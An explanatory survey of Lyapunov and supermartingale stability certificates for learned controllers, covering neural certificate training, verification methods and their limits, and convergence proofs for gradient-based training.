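# Can stability certificates such as Lyapunov or supermartingale bounds guarantee the behaviour of deployed learned systems?

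## What do Lyapunov functions and supermartingales prove?

A stability certificate is a function that assigns a non-negative number to each state a system can be in, together with a proof that this number does not rise, or does not rise on average, as the system runs. If the number is small at the start and large in every failure state, the system either never fails or fails with a small probability that one can calculate in advance. The method dates from the 1890s and belongs to control theory, the study of how to steer machines and processes. Interest in it has grown because many controllers are now learned, meaning that a training procedure sets their parameters instead of a designer.

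Tests of a learned controller cover only the cases somebody tried. In the seminar talk *The Treachery of Certificates* (2026), Neustroev points out that simulation cannot cover the remaining cases when the system is meant to run indefinitely, because it would have to follow every possible noise sequence. A certificate replaces those runs with a few inequalities that are checked state by state.

### A pendulum with friction

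The state of a system consists of the variables that, with the current input and noise, determine what it does next. For a pendulum, these are the angle φ from the hanging position and the angular speed ω. The dynamics are the rule for how the state changes. For the pendulum, φ changes at the rate ω, and ω changes at the rate −a sin φ − bω, where a stands for the pull of gravity and b for friction. A specification is a formal statement of the desired behaviour, for instance that the bob never rises to the height of its pivot, which means φ stays between −90 and 90 degrees.

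There is no handy formula for φ as a function of time, but the specification does not need one. Consider the energy, in the form that a course exercise from UC Berkeley uses:

V = ½ω² + a(1 − cos φ)

V is zero when the pendulum hangs still. By the chain rule, V changes at the rate ω(−a sin φ − bω) + aω sin φ. The two gravity terms cancel and leave −bω², which is never positive, so V never rises. If the pendulum is released at rest from 60 degrees, V starts at a/2. At 90 degrees, V would be at least a, so the bob never reaches that angle at any future time.

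A Lyapunov function is a non-negative function V that decreases along every path of a deterministic system until the system reaches its target. For a system that moves in steps from x to f(x), the decrease condition is V(f(x)) ≤ V(x), with strict inequality away from the target if the system is to arrive there. For any level c, the states where V is at most c form a sublevel set. If x₀ is in this set, then V(x₁) ≤ V(x₀) ≤ c, so x₁ is in it too, and by the same argument so is every later state. The sublevel set is therefore an invariant set, which means the system cannot leave it once inside. The same holds in continuous time, because V would have to rise above c for the system to leave, and the condition on its rate of change rules that out. Kushner (1974), in *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability*, stresses how useful it is that a local calculation, one step from each state, yields a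 conclusion about whole paths.

The pendulum's energy does not quite meet the strict definition, because V momentarily stops decreasing at the top of each swing, where ω is zero. Tedrake (2024), in the MIT course notes *Underactuated Robotics*, handles this case with LaSalle's theorem, which says that the system converges to the largest invariant set on which V has stopped decreasing. For a pendulum released from rest anywhere short of upright, that set contains only the hanging position.

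Aleksandr Lyapunov published his method in his 1892 doctoral thesis, *The General Problem of Stability of Motions*. Dirichlet had already used conservation of energy to prove that a mechanical system is stable where its potential energy is lowest. According to Hatvani's *Aleksandr Lyapunov, the man who created the modern theory of stability* (2019), Lyapunov discovered that Dirichlet's proof works for any system of differential equations, mechanical or not, if someone can find a function that acts like an energy. There is no general algorithm for finding one, and Hatvani cites the Soviet mathematician Yevgenii Barbashin's view that it takes a mixture of luck and art. Researchers now often use neural networks for this step.

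The decrease condition often holds only near the target, in which case the certificate covers only starting states in that neighbourhood. Tedrake's example is a single variable x that changes at the rate −x + x³. With V = ½x², the rate of change of V is −x² + x⁴, which is negative between −1 and 1, except at zero, and positive outside that interval. The system converges to zero from every starting state inside the interval and from none outside it. In this example, the certificate therefore gives the exact region of attraction, which is the set of starting states from which the system is sure to reach its target.

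Suppose the coefficient of x³ in the example is uncertain, somewhere between 0.75 and 1.5. The same V still works for every value in that range, but only for x within about 0.82 of zero, so the guaranteed region is smaller. Suppose instead that an unknown constant push of up to 0.25 in either direction acts on x. If x starts within 0.25 of zero, it may then drift outwards instead of settling at zero, but any x that starts within about 0.82 of zero stays within that distance. So when a steady disturbance has a known limit, we can't guarantee that the state reaches zero, but we can still guarantee that it stays within a given region.

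### Noise, and Ville's inequality

Random noise usually has no such limit, and even a well-controlled system will now and then have a step on which V goes up. Kushner, a mathematician at Brown University, noted in an early report, *Stochastic Stability and the Design of Feedback Controls*, that this is what makes the random case harder: V no longer falls along each path. One can still ask that it not rise on average. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is no higher than its present value:

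E[Vₙ₊₁ | the past] ≤ Vₙ

The standard example of a supermartingale is a gambler's fortune in a game that is fair or unfavourable to the gambler. Jean Ville brought martingales, the exactly fair case, into probability theory in a 1939 book in French. Glenn Shafer has translated part of it as *A Counterexample to Richard von Mises's Theory of Collectives* (2005). Ville's inequality bounds the probability that such a fortune ever reaches a given level.

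The derivation is short. Let V be a non-negative supermartingale that starts at V(0), and choose a level c above V(0). Watch the process until it first reaches c, and freeze it there. The frozen process is still a supermartingale, because a quantity that has stopped moving does not rise. Its expected value at any time t is therefore at most V(0). On the runs that have reached c by time t, the frozen value is at least c; on all other runs it is at least zero. So the expected value is at least c times the probability of having reached c, which gives

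P(V reaches c by time t) ≤ V(0)/c

The right-hand side does not contain t, so the bound holds for all time. With V(0) = 0.01 and c = 1, the probability that V ever reaches 1 is at most 1 per cent.

Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University attribute part of the slack in this bound to overshoot, which is how far V jumps past c when it crosses. Suppose a gambler starts with one penny and stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin. Seven wins in a row turn the penny into £1.28, so the chance of ever holding a pound is 1 in 128, or 0.78 per cent. The bound is 1 per cent, and dividing it by 1.28, the factor by which the gambler overshoots the pound, gives the exact chance. When V moves continuously and is exactly fair, there is no overshoot and the bound is an equality. In that case, a tighter bound needs a better V. If V² also satisfies the decrease condition, applying the same argument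 to V² turns 0.01 into 0.0001, and Kushner's report recommends looking for the highest power that still qualifies. Usually there is a limit, since the powers of a Lyapunov function need not be Lyapunov functions.

Neustroev applies these ideas to a robot that should reach a target without entering an unsafe region. Suppose V is at most 0.01 on every starting state and at least 1 on every unsafe state, and that it falls on average at some minimum rate everywhere outside the target and the unsafe region. Then, with probability at least 99 per cent, the robot reaches the target without first entering the unsafe region. The guarantee ends on arrival. No inequality constrains V on the target itself, so the dynamics may carry the robot back out towards the unsafe region. This is why the proof uses the frozen process rather than the raw values of V. More broadly, Neustroev argues that a proof needs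 the dynamics, an account of what information is available when, and a stopping rule, as well as V. Practitioners often conflate the function with the process, and Neustroev argues that the method is sound because it keeps them separate. The dynamics need particular attention in a learned system, because if an update changes the controller, someone has to prove the inequalities for V again.

### When V can rise

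Noise that persists at the target breaks the supermartingale condition near the target, where the system spends most of its time. In one of Neustroev's examples, a stable spiral with steady noise of strength σ, the squared distance V from the centre changes on average at the rate −2aV + 2σ², where a is now the strength of the inward pull. This rate is negative far from the centre but becomes positive once V falls below σ²/a. At the target itself, noise can only move the system away. Steinhardt and Tedrake point out in *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2011) that, for smooth enough dynamics, no choice of V gives a supermartingale of the required kind unless the noise dies away at the target.

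Their remedy, which goes back to work by Kushner in 1966, is to let V rise a little. Suppose its expected next value is at most its present value plus a small amount β. Freeze the process on reaching c as before. After T steps the expected value is at most V(0) + βT, and so

P(V reaches c within T steps) ≤ (V(0) + βT)/c

The bound now depends on the running time. With V(0) = 0.01 and c = 1 as before, and β = 0.0001, the bound is 2 per cent after 100 steps, 5 per cent after 400 and 11 per cent after 1,000. After 10,000 steps it is 1.01, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. A controller that acts 100 times a second takes 10,000 steps in 100 seconds.

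A bound above 1 does not show that the system has failed, and a better V can keep the bound below 1 for much longer. Steinhardt and Tedrake used functions that grow exponentially with the square of the distance from the target, so that V at the edge of the permitted region is far larger than its allowed rise per step. They tested this on a pendulum balanced upright by a controller, with random shocks at each of 100 steps a second, and bounded the probability that it tips more than 30 degrees within an hour, or 360,000 steps. Their V is about 30 million at the edge, while the allowed rise of roughly 0.03 per step adds up to about 9,000 over the hour. The resulting bound is below 1 in 1,000 for a fairly large range of starting positions.

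They proved the inequality at every point of the region, not only at sampled points, by reducing it to conditions on polynomials and having a solver write those polynomials as sums of squares, which cannot be negative. This required polynomial dynamics, so they replaced the sine in the pendulum's equation with the first terms of its series. The theorem therefore applies strictly to the approximate equation, though the error in the sine is under a tenth of a per cent at 30 degrees.

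The guarantees were very conservative. Steinhardt and Tedrake estimated the pendulum's actual failure probability at about 1 in 10 billion, some ten million times smaller than the verified figure. They still considered the result close enough in practice, because the set of starts with, for example, a 99 per cent chance of success came out nearly the right size. The method did less well on the rimless wheel, a spoked hub that rolls down an uneven slope as a simple model of walking. The version that handled the noise faithfully could guarantee no more than even odds of survival beyond 50 impacts. Approximating the noise raised this to 12,647 impacts, but the bound then no longer strictly applied to the original wheel. An earlier calculation on a grid of states had put the expected time to failure at 643,600 impacts. Later work has tried to narrow such gaps for a fixed running time by letting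 V change with time, as Ghanbarpour, Berger and Sankaranarayanan (2025) do in *Controlled Supermartingale Functions for Stochastic Differential Equations*.

However, no choice of V can make the finite-time bound useful for all time if the noise is unbounded and never fades. For example, a variable might halve at each step and then receive a Gaussian shock, which has no maximum size, with standard deviation 0.25. The variable is stable on average, and its mean square settles at 1/12. But from every point between −1 and 1, the next shock has at least a 6 in 100,000 chance of pushing it out of that range. The chance of staying in the range for n steps is therefore at most 0.99994ⁿ, which is below 0.3 per cent by step 100,000 and goes to zero. The variable is certain to leave the range eventually, and it would also leave a wider one, though later.

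Kushner distinguishes paths that remain bounded from recurrent paths, which keep returning to some bounded set however far they stray. If V falls on average by at least ε per step outside the set, the mean time to return is at most V/ε. Recurrence may be enough stability for a market price, the application Kushner had in mind. It is of little use for a robot on a cliff path, or any other system in which a single excursion does the damage. An honest guarantee for such a system has a time limit.

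### Three places to put a certificate

In these arguments, x can be any quantity that changes according to a rule, not just the position of a machine. For learned systems, there are three candidates for x.

V can be a function of a controlled system's state, with the learned controller as part of the dynamics. The specification and the proof then concern the same variables, so a bound on V bounds the system's behaviour as long as the real machine follows the dynamics assumed in the proof.

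V can also be a function of the model's parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. The dynamics are then the training rule, which takes the current θ to the next, and a falling V may show that training settles down. It does not establish the deployed system's behaviour, meaning what the system outputs or does. Suppose a model has one parameter and answers yes whenever θx is positive, where x is the input. If training moves θ from 0.1 to −0.001, V = θ² falls from 0.01 to 0.000001, but the model's answer reverses for every input except zero.

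V can also be a running score that a monitor computes from observations after release. If the score is a nonnegative supermartingale whenever a stated hypothesis is true (a "test supermartingale"), Ville's inequality limits false alarms. A score that starts at 1 has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100 while the hypothesis holds. *The extended Ville's inequality for nonintegrable nonnegative supermartingales* (2023) extends a form of the inequality to scores whose expected value is infinite. The monitored system is no safer, however, unless someone acts on the alarm.

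A proof can be correct in any of the three places, but the places differ in how directly the quantity in the proof describes what the system does. For deployed learned systems, the question is which of these proofs guarantee something about behaviour, and under what assumptions.

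## What has been proved about learned controllers that no longer change?

Once training has ended and nobody updates the parameters, a learned controller is a fixed function π from states to actions. The state x then moves to f(x, π(x)), with or without noise, and the theorems on Lyapunov functions and supermartingales apply as they do to any other system. The difficulty is finding a Lyapunov function or supermartingale V and proving that it satisfies the required inequality. A system controlled by a network rarely has a quantity like a pendulum's energy that can serve as V, so researchers train a second network for that purpose. The inequality then contains one network inside another, and nobody can check it by hand. Researchers instead use a verifier, a program that proves an inequality for every point of a region.

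### Training on counterexamples

The usual method alternates between a learner and a verifier. The learner draws sample states and adjusts V to reduce a penalty for violated inequalities. For instance, if V must be at least β on unsafe states, an unsafe sample x with V(x) < β adds β − V(x) to the penalty. The learner can also adjust the controller at the same time, to move it towards behaviour that can be certified. The verifier then searches the whole region for a state where an inequality fails. Any such state, called a counterexample, goes into the training set, and the learner starts again.

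The loop ends when the verifier proves that no counterexample exists. If time runs out first, it is unclear whether the controller is unstable, V is badly chosen or the verifier is too weak.

In *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) trained a controller and a supermartingale together for noisy systems. Their loop extended earlier ones for deterministic systems and for noisy systems that cannot leave the target region once they enter it.

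Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, report that training the controller and V together from random parameters often fails to converge, because a random controller may well make the system unstable. They therefore first train the controller to imitate a linear-quadratic regulator, a textbook design for a linear approximation of the dynamics. They then fit V to that controller, and finally train both together.

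### Reaching a target without passing through danger

Neustroev's robot must reach a target without entering an unsafe region on the way, a task called a reach-avoid specification. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of certificate, scaled differently. The certificate is a non-negative function V that is at most 1 on every starting state and at least β on every unsafe state, and its expected rate of change is negative everywhere outside the target and the unsafe region.

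Ville's inequality then gives a success probability of at least 1 − 1/β, which is 95 per cent for β = 20. Because the rate of change is negative, it stays below some −ε on a closed and bounded region, so the system eventually reaches one place or the other, taking at most V/ε units of time on average.

The theorem comes from Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, who brought neural certificates to systems that move in continuous time under random noise. For a single state variable with average motion m and noise strength s, the expected rate of change of V is

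m V′ + ½ s² V″

The second term appears because noise raises the average of any function that curves upwards. Certificates for deterministic systems leave this term out, and certificates for systems that move in steps describe continuous time only approximately. Neustroev and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a quantity that grows at a rate equal to its own size. It follows eᵗ without noise, but when the noise is proportional to its size, a typical path grows only about as fast as the square root of eᵗ. The second derivative also restricts the choice of network for V. ReLU networks, which consist of flat pieces joined at kinks, do not have one, so Kong and colleagues use smooth activation functions.

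### The function and the process

As before, the proof uses a frozen process, and Neustroev adds that V does not determine which frozen process to use. The process freezes when it reaches the target, and it can also freeze either when V first reaches β or when the state first enters the unsafe region. Both choices give supermartingales, but they may freeze the process at different times.

The process must also meet the theorem's side conditions, and a proof that overlooks one can be unsound. Suppose a trained V is at most 0.01 on the starting states and at least 1 on the unsafe ones, but falls as low as −0.5 somewhere in between. Ville's inequality requires a non-negative process, so one must add 0.5 to V everywhere before applying it. The bound on the risk is then 0.51/1.5, or 34 per cent, rather than the 1 per cent obtained by dividing 0.01 by 1. A process that starts at 0.01 and jumps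 to either 1 or −0.5, with probabilities that keep its expected value at 0.01, attains this bound, reaching 1 with probability 34 per cent.

The distinction matters most for claims that the state stays somewhere permanently. Ansaripour and colleagues want the state to settle in a region for good, even though noise can push it out. Their V must fall by at least ε per step on average wherever V is at least M. Outside the region, V must be at least M + LΔ + δ, where Δ is the longest possible step, L is the most V can change per unit distance, and δ is positive.

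The states where V is at most M form a core inside the region, and the system reaches this core with probability 1. A single step out of the core raises V to at most M + LΔ. By Ville's argument, the probability that the system then leaves the region before returning to the core is at most p = (M + LΔ)/(M + LΔ + δ), which is less than 1. The theorem therefore bounds the probability of leaving the region N times by pᴺ, so with probability 1 the system eventually stops leaving it.

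That conclusion does not follow. The bound p describes a process that is stopped when it returns to the core, whereas the real system keeps running and has another chance to leave. For example, a walker on the positions 0 to 10 might move up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7, staying put instead of stepping off either end. Let V be the position, with M = 1, δ = 1 and the positions 0, 1 and 2 as the region. Every condition holds, because V falls on average by at least 0.4 from each position above zero and is at least 3 outside the region. But three moves up in a row take the walker out of the region from any position inside it. The chance of this is 2.7 per cent in every block of three steps, so with probability 1 the walker leaves the region infinitely often.

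The conditions do prove recurrence in Kushner's sense, meaning that the state keeps returning to the core. The verified inequalities support this weaker conclusion for the two noisy control tasks on which Ansaripour and colleagues tested their method. The 2025 certificate of Neustroev and colleagues has a similar limitation. It includes a second ratio for the probability of remaining in the target after arrival, but because V may rise inside an innermost set, the ratio cannot cover all later time without further facts about the dynamics there.

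### Specifications that need memory

Some tasks involve order or repetition, such as fetching a part, delivering it and starting again. A function of position alone cannot express such a task, because the same position may be correct before the pick-up and wrong after it. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) adds an automaton, a finite set of stages with rules for moving between them, and defines V on pairs of state and stage. The resulting certificates cover every specification in linear temporal logic, a standard language for statements such as "always", "eventually" and "infinitely often".

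Earlier certificates for this whole class could establish only that a specification holds with probability 1, but Henzinger and colleagues can bound probabilities below 1. In their running example, a random walk starts between 2 and 3, moves at each step by a uniformly random amount between −2 and 1, and freezes permanently if it passes 100. The specification is that the walk visits zero or below infinitely often. Because the walk drifts downwards but has a tiny chance of freezing first, the specification holds with probability slightly below 1. Their algorithm requires polynomial dynamics and polynomial controllers, and they tested it on random walks, so it has not yet covered neural controllers.

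Reinforcement learning may offer another source of certificates because it already estimates a value function, which is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards discounted. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) choose rewards so that the value rises on average while the system approaches the states it has to revisit. The maximum value minus the current value then falls on average, so it can serve as the certificate. This works if the controller meets the specification with probability 1 and the expected wait for a reward never exceeds some number of steps H.

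The guaranteed fall per step is (1 − γ)γᴴ⁻¹, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the fall is 0.0037 for H = 100 but only 0.0000004 for H = 1,000, while the function itself ranges up to 100. A trained network would have to approximate the value function very closely to preserve so small a fall. Abate and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by using finite grid worlds, where they could solve for the value function directly.

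### From sampled states to every state

A region contains infinitely many states, but a computer can check only finitely many. One way to extend a finite check to the whole region is to use a Lipschitz constant, which caps how fast a function can change. Let D(x) be the expected change in V over one step from x. Suppose that V changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, and that two states move to next states at most 4 times as far apart. Then D changes by at most 2 × 4 + 2 = 10 per unit of distance. If every state is within 0.01 of a grid point, D at any state is at most 0.1 higher than at the nearest grid point. So if D is below −0.1 at every grid point, it is negative throughout the region.

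Ansaripour and colleagues note that all the standard activation functions have such a cap, so ordinary neural networks qualify. But the grid grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. A spacing of 0.01 on a unit cube means 10,000 cells in two dimensions and a trillion in six. At a million cells a second, checking them all would take a hundredth of a second in two dimensions, nearly twelve days in six, and about three million years in ten. A loose estimate of the Lipschitz constant makes this worse, because doubling the estimate halves the permitted spacing, which means 4 times as many cells in two dimensions and 64 times as many in six.

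Near the target, D shrinks to zero and no spacing is fine enough, so verifiers usually leave out a small neighbourhood around the target. As Ledesma Martin and Pauli acknowledge, the proof then shows at best that the state ends up close to the target, not that it converges to it.

Interval bounds avoid using a single worst-case constant. The verifier passes the range of each variable in a cell through the network, layer by layer, to get a range that is sure to contain every output. These ranges tend to be too wide because the calculation does not account for several quantities depending on the same x. For x between 0 and 1, for example, it places x − x between −1 and 1. Smaller cells reduce the error, so the verifier splits only the cells whose bounds are not yet good enough, a strategy known as branch and bound.

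Kong and colleagues build the bounds into training. Their penalty is the worst violation that the interval bounds allow in each cell, so once it reaches zero the proof is complete, with no separate verification step. They compared this with the 2025 method of Neustroev and colleagues, which trains on samples and verifies afterwards. On geometric Brownian motion with three variables, in which noise grows in proportion to the state, the older method ran out of memory at 434,186 cells, while the new one finished with 7,319. On a pendulum with two variables, the older method was faster, taking 129 seconds while the new one took 423.

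The new method still slows down sharply as variables are added. On benchmark systems without a learned controller, it took 11 minutes for three variables, 71 minutes for four and almost 32 hours for five, which required 342,208 cells. The hardest case with a learned controller was a simulated XV-15, a NASA tilt-rotor aircraft, which had to go from near-hover to forward flight. The model has three state variables, and training the controller and V together took 23 hours. Kong and colleagues proved that the controller succeeds with a probability of at least 95 per cent, the threshold they had set, and all their simulated flights succeeded.

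### Exact methods

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver uses logic to search for a counterexample, meaning a state that satisfies the system's equations but violates a required inequality. If it rules out every such state, it has proved that the inequality holds. dReal, a solver often used for this purpose, works to a numerical tolerance, so it may return false counterexamples that mislead the learner.

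The check can be more direct when V is a ReLU network. Each neuron outputs either zero or its input, so the state space divides into regions, each with a fixed pattern of active neurons, and V is linear within each region. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) enumerates these regions and checks each one separately. If V is positive at the corners of a region, it is positive throughout. The rate of change of V is its slope multiplied by the dynamics, and since the slope is constant within a region, only the dynamics have to be bounded, which is done by branch and bound. The paper also proves that checking such a V is co-NP-complete, so no method can be fast on every instance unless P = NP.

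The hardest system tested was a two-joint robot arm with four state variables and a controller of four layers of 64 neurons. Hyperlyve trained and proved a V for it in 53 minutes. Two tools that rely on dReal, Fossil and LyZNet, did not finish within an hour. Two leading branch-and-bound verifiers, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, could not check the finished V within an hour, while Hyperlyve checked it in 143 seconds.

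| Source | System | State variables | Learned controller | What the verifier proved | Time, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | Pendulum with noise | 2 | Yes | Reach-avoid, at least 95% | 5 minutes |
| Kong and colleagues | XV-15 aircraft with noise | 3 | Yes | Reach-avoid, at least 95% | 23 hours |
| Kong and colleagues | Geometric Brownian motion | 5 | No | Reach-avoid, at least 95% | 32 hours |
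| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Pendulum | 2 | Yes | A region of attraction | 4 minutes |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | Yes | V falls throughout a box | 11 seconds |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Two-joint arm | 4 | Yes | V falls throughout a box | 53 minutes |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Epidemic on a network | 10 | No | V falls throughout a box | 77 seconds |

The machines and tasks differ, so the times are only a rough guide, but they show that the number of variables alone is a poor measure of difficulty. The epidemic model has ten variables, though its dynamics are simple and its V has only 107 regions. The arm has four variables, 3,010 regions and a neural network in its dynamics.

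### How large is the certified region?

A V that falls throughout a box does not guarantee that every path starting in the box converges, because a path may leave the box first. In one of the test systems of Yarbrough and colleagues, the first variable changes at the rate −x₁ + x₁x₂, and the box runs from −10 to 10 in both directions. At the corner where both variables are 10, x₁ grows at a rate of 90, so the path immediately leaves the box and enters a region where nobody has checked V. Mathematicians know by other means that this system converges from every starting point, but the inequalities alone do not justify counting the whole box as certified, as Yarbrough and colleagues do.

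Ledesma Martin and Pauli take the extra step by finding the lowest value of V in a band just outside the box, wide enough that the state cannot cross it in one time step. The states in the box with V below this value form an invariant set, which is the certified region of attraction. This region can be much smaller than the box. For their pendulum, the box has an area of 576 (angle times angular speed), while the certified region averaged 132 with their best type of network and 60 with a plain quadratic V.

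Enlarging the box after training, for as long as the verifier could still prove that V falls, raised these averages to 821 and 324. On the second task, steering a vehicle along a circular path, the order reversed, and after enlargement the quadratic V certified an average area of 56 while the best network certified 24. The greater flexibility of a neural V therefore doesn't always make the certified region larger.

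These networks are tiny by current standards, with 177 parameters in the controller and 342 in the best-performing V. The proofs also concern equations that advance in steps of 0.05 seconds, so they don't cover any difference between those equations and a real pendulum.

### Proofs for most states

For systems with many variables, Kong and colleagues offer a method that takes less computation but does not claim to cover every state. They draw N random states, impose the inequalities only there, and optimise only the last layer of V, which makes the task a linear programme. If that layer has d parameters and N is at least 2(ln(1/η) + d)/q, then with confidence 1 − η the inequalities fail on at most a fraction q of the region. The number of state variables does not appear in the formula.

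With a million samples, the method handled a ten-variable system in 94 seconds. The confidence was 1 − 10⁻⁹, the fraction q was 0.00013, and the formula 1 − 1/β gave a success probability of 0.999994. That probability is conditional on the inequalities also being true in the remaining fraction of the region, which the method does not establish. The confidence level refers to the random choice of samples, not to runs of the system.

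In ten dimensions, even a fraction of 0.00013 is the volume of a cube with sides 41 per cent as long as those of the whole region, compared with about 1 per cent in two dimensions. The bad states could also form a thin wall that every path to the target has to cross. For a safety argument, a result of this kind is therefore closer to very thorough testing than to a proof. It is still considerably stronger than ordinary training. When Kong and colleagues skipped the last-layer optimisation and used the pre-trained V, every case study had at least one sample that violated an inequality.

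### Can the verifier be wrong?

A computer proof is reliable only if the program that produces it is correct. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen verifiers performed on a common set of problems, some of them about stability. One benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, contains a neural controller and a Lyapunov function V for a two-dimensional quadrotor. The task is to prove Lyapunov stability on rings of states where V lies between two given values. To let more tools attempt the problem, its designers replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so a proof applies to that network rather than to the original equations.

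Another benchmark, cersyve, covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables. It merges the controller, the dynamics and the safety certificate into a single network, and the verifier must show that the certificate respects the safety constraints and defines an invariant set. These conditions must hold over the entire bounded state space, whereas most problems in the competition concern a small neighbourhood of one input. This narrower scope lets the competition include an image classifier with 138 million parameters alongside controllers with only a few inputs, since some of the classifier's problems alter just one pixel of a picture.

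α,β-CROWN won overall and Vibecheck came second. Both run on graphics processors and combine branch and bound with linear bounds, a tighter relative of interval bounds. In the main track, however, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 of these, NeuralSAT in fourth place had 94, and the winner had one. The published count does not separate false proofs from the other errors, but a false proof is the dangerous kind, since it could certify an unstable controller.

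Rounding is another difficulty. Verifiers usually reason about exact real numbers, but the networks run in finite precision, so a state very close to the boundary of an inequality can satisfy it on one machine and violate it on another. The organisers chose one software version as the reference for judging counterexamples, which makes the results reproducible but does not determine which answer is right. In the longer term, they would like every tool to output its full proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check it.

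## Does a proof that training converges say how the trained model will behave?

The controllers in the previous section had finished training. During training, V is a function of the parameters θ, usually the loss, which measures the model's average error on the training data.

### How large can a step be?

Write F(θ) for the loss and g for its gradient, the vector that points in the direction in which F rises fastest. Gradient descent moves from θ to θ − ηg, where η is the step size. Let λ be the greatest curvature of F, meaning the fastest rate at which its slope changes per unit of distance. A move d then changes the loss by at most g·d + ½λ‖d‖². With d = −ηg, this becomes the descent inequality:

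F(θ − ηg) ≤ F(θ) − η(1 − ½λη)‖g‖²

So the loss must fall if η is below 2/λ, unless g is already zero. A larger step can overshoot a minimum and increase the loss. For example, the loss F = 10θ² has curvature 20, so the limit is 0.1. Each step multiplies θ by 1 − 20η. With η = 0.09 the multiplier is −0.8, so θ changes sign each step but approaches zero. With η = 0.11 the multiplier is −1.2, so θ moves further from zero each step.

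*Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) uses the inequality to show that the gradient becomes small. Let V be the loss minus its lowest possible value. Since V cannot go below zero, its drops add up to at most its starting value V₀. With η = 1/λ, each drop is at least ‖g‖²/(2λ), so the smallest ‖g‖² in the first K steps is at most 2λV₀/K.

A point where the gradient is zero may be a poor local minimum or a saddle. From a random start, gradient descent with small enough steps avoids ordinary saddles with probability 1, but Weissmann points out that this result does not limit how long it takes to escape one. A proof that training reaches the lowest possible loss needs a further assumption, for example that ‖g‖² is always at least a fixed multiple of V.

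### Noisy gradients

Computing the full gradient takes a pass through all the training data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a few random examples instead, so the loss may rise on any given step. Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund published the standard tool for this case in 1971. Their theorem concerns "almost supermartingales", non-negative quantities Z that satisfy

E[Zₖ₊₁ | the past] ≤ (1 + Aₖ)Zₖ + Bₖ − Cₖ

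where A, B and C are also non-negative. If the sums of all the A's and all the B's are finite, then with probability 1 Z converges to a finite value and the sum of the C's is finite too.

The proof turns Z into a true supermartingale by dividing out the growth factors 1 + A and subtracting the accumulated B's. It then freezes the process once the sum of the B's reaches a chosen level, much as the derivation of Ville's inequality freezes V. This gives the process a fixed lower bound, so it converges by Doob's theorem that any supermartingale with such a bound converges.

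To apply this to SGD, Weissmann takes Z to be V and makes three assumptions:

- The loss has a lower bound, and its curvature is nowhere greater than λ.
- The gradient estimates are right on average, and their variance is at most c(1 + V) for some constant c.
- The step sizes ηₖ shrink, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, as with ηₖ = 1/k.

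The descent inequality, averaged over the random examples, then has the required form. A and B are both ½cλη², so they have finite sums, and C is about η‖g‖². Since the C's have a finite sum while the step sizes do not, the gradient cannot stay above any positive level. The theorem thus shows that the loss converges and that the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. *A Unified Convergence Theorem for Stochastic Optimization Methods* (2022) strengthens the second result by proving that the gradient tends to zero with probability 1.

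A constant step size breaks the condition on the steps, because B is then the same at every step and its sum is infinite, just as the allowance β eventually made the finite-time bound useless. Shrinking the steps is a particular problem for a controller that learns in use, because it can no longer adapt once they are close to zero. Steps proportional to 1/√k also break the condition. For these, Weissmann proves a weaker result, that the smallest expected squared gradient in K steps shrinks roughly like log K/√K. In reinforcement learning, *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies algorithms whose B terms do not have a finite sum and extends the theorem, though not far enough to cover them fully.

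### The edge of stability

The assumption about curvature also fails. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks with full gradients, so there was no sampling noise. They tracked the sharpness, which is their term for the greatest curvature of the loss at the current parameters. The sharpness tended to rise as long as it was below 2/η. Once it passed 2/η, the parameters began to oscillate along the most curved direction, as they do for 10θ² when the step is too large, and the loss spiked.

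Training did not diverge, however. The sharpness settled at or just above 2/η, and the loss went up and down from step to step while falling over longer periods. When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness rose again and levelled off near 300, the new value of 2/η. They found the same pattern in eleven architectures trained on a small set of images and in a transformer trained on text.

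A small enough step size avoids the problem but makes training much slower. When one standard image classifier was trained with tiny steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying within the limit throughout would therefore require a step size below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, for which the limit is 12.5, training took 329 steps. So at any reasonable step size, the descent inequality does not guarantee that the loss falls at each step, and proofs that depend on it do not apply to the training run.

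With SGD, the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value. But Cohen and colleagues observed that single SGD updates sometimes raised the loss even in expectation, so the loss is not a supermartingale on those updates. They also observed that smaller steps or larger batches of examples would have lowered the expected loss.

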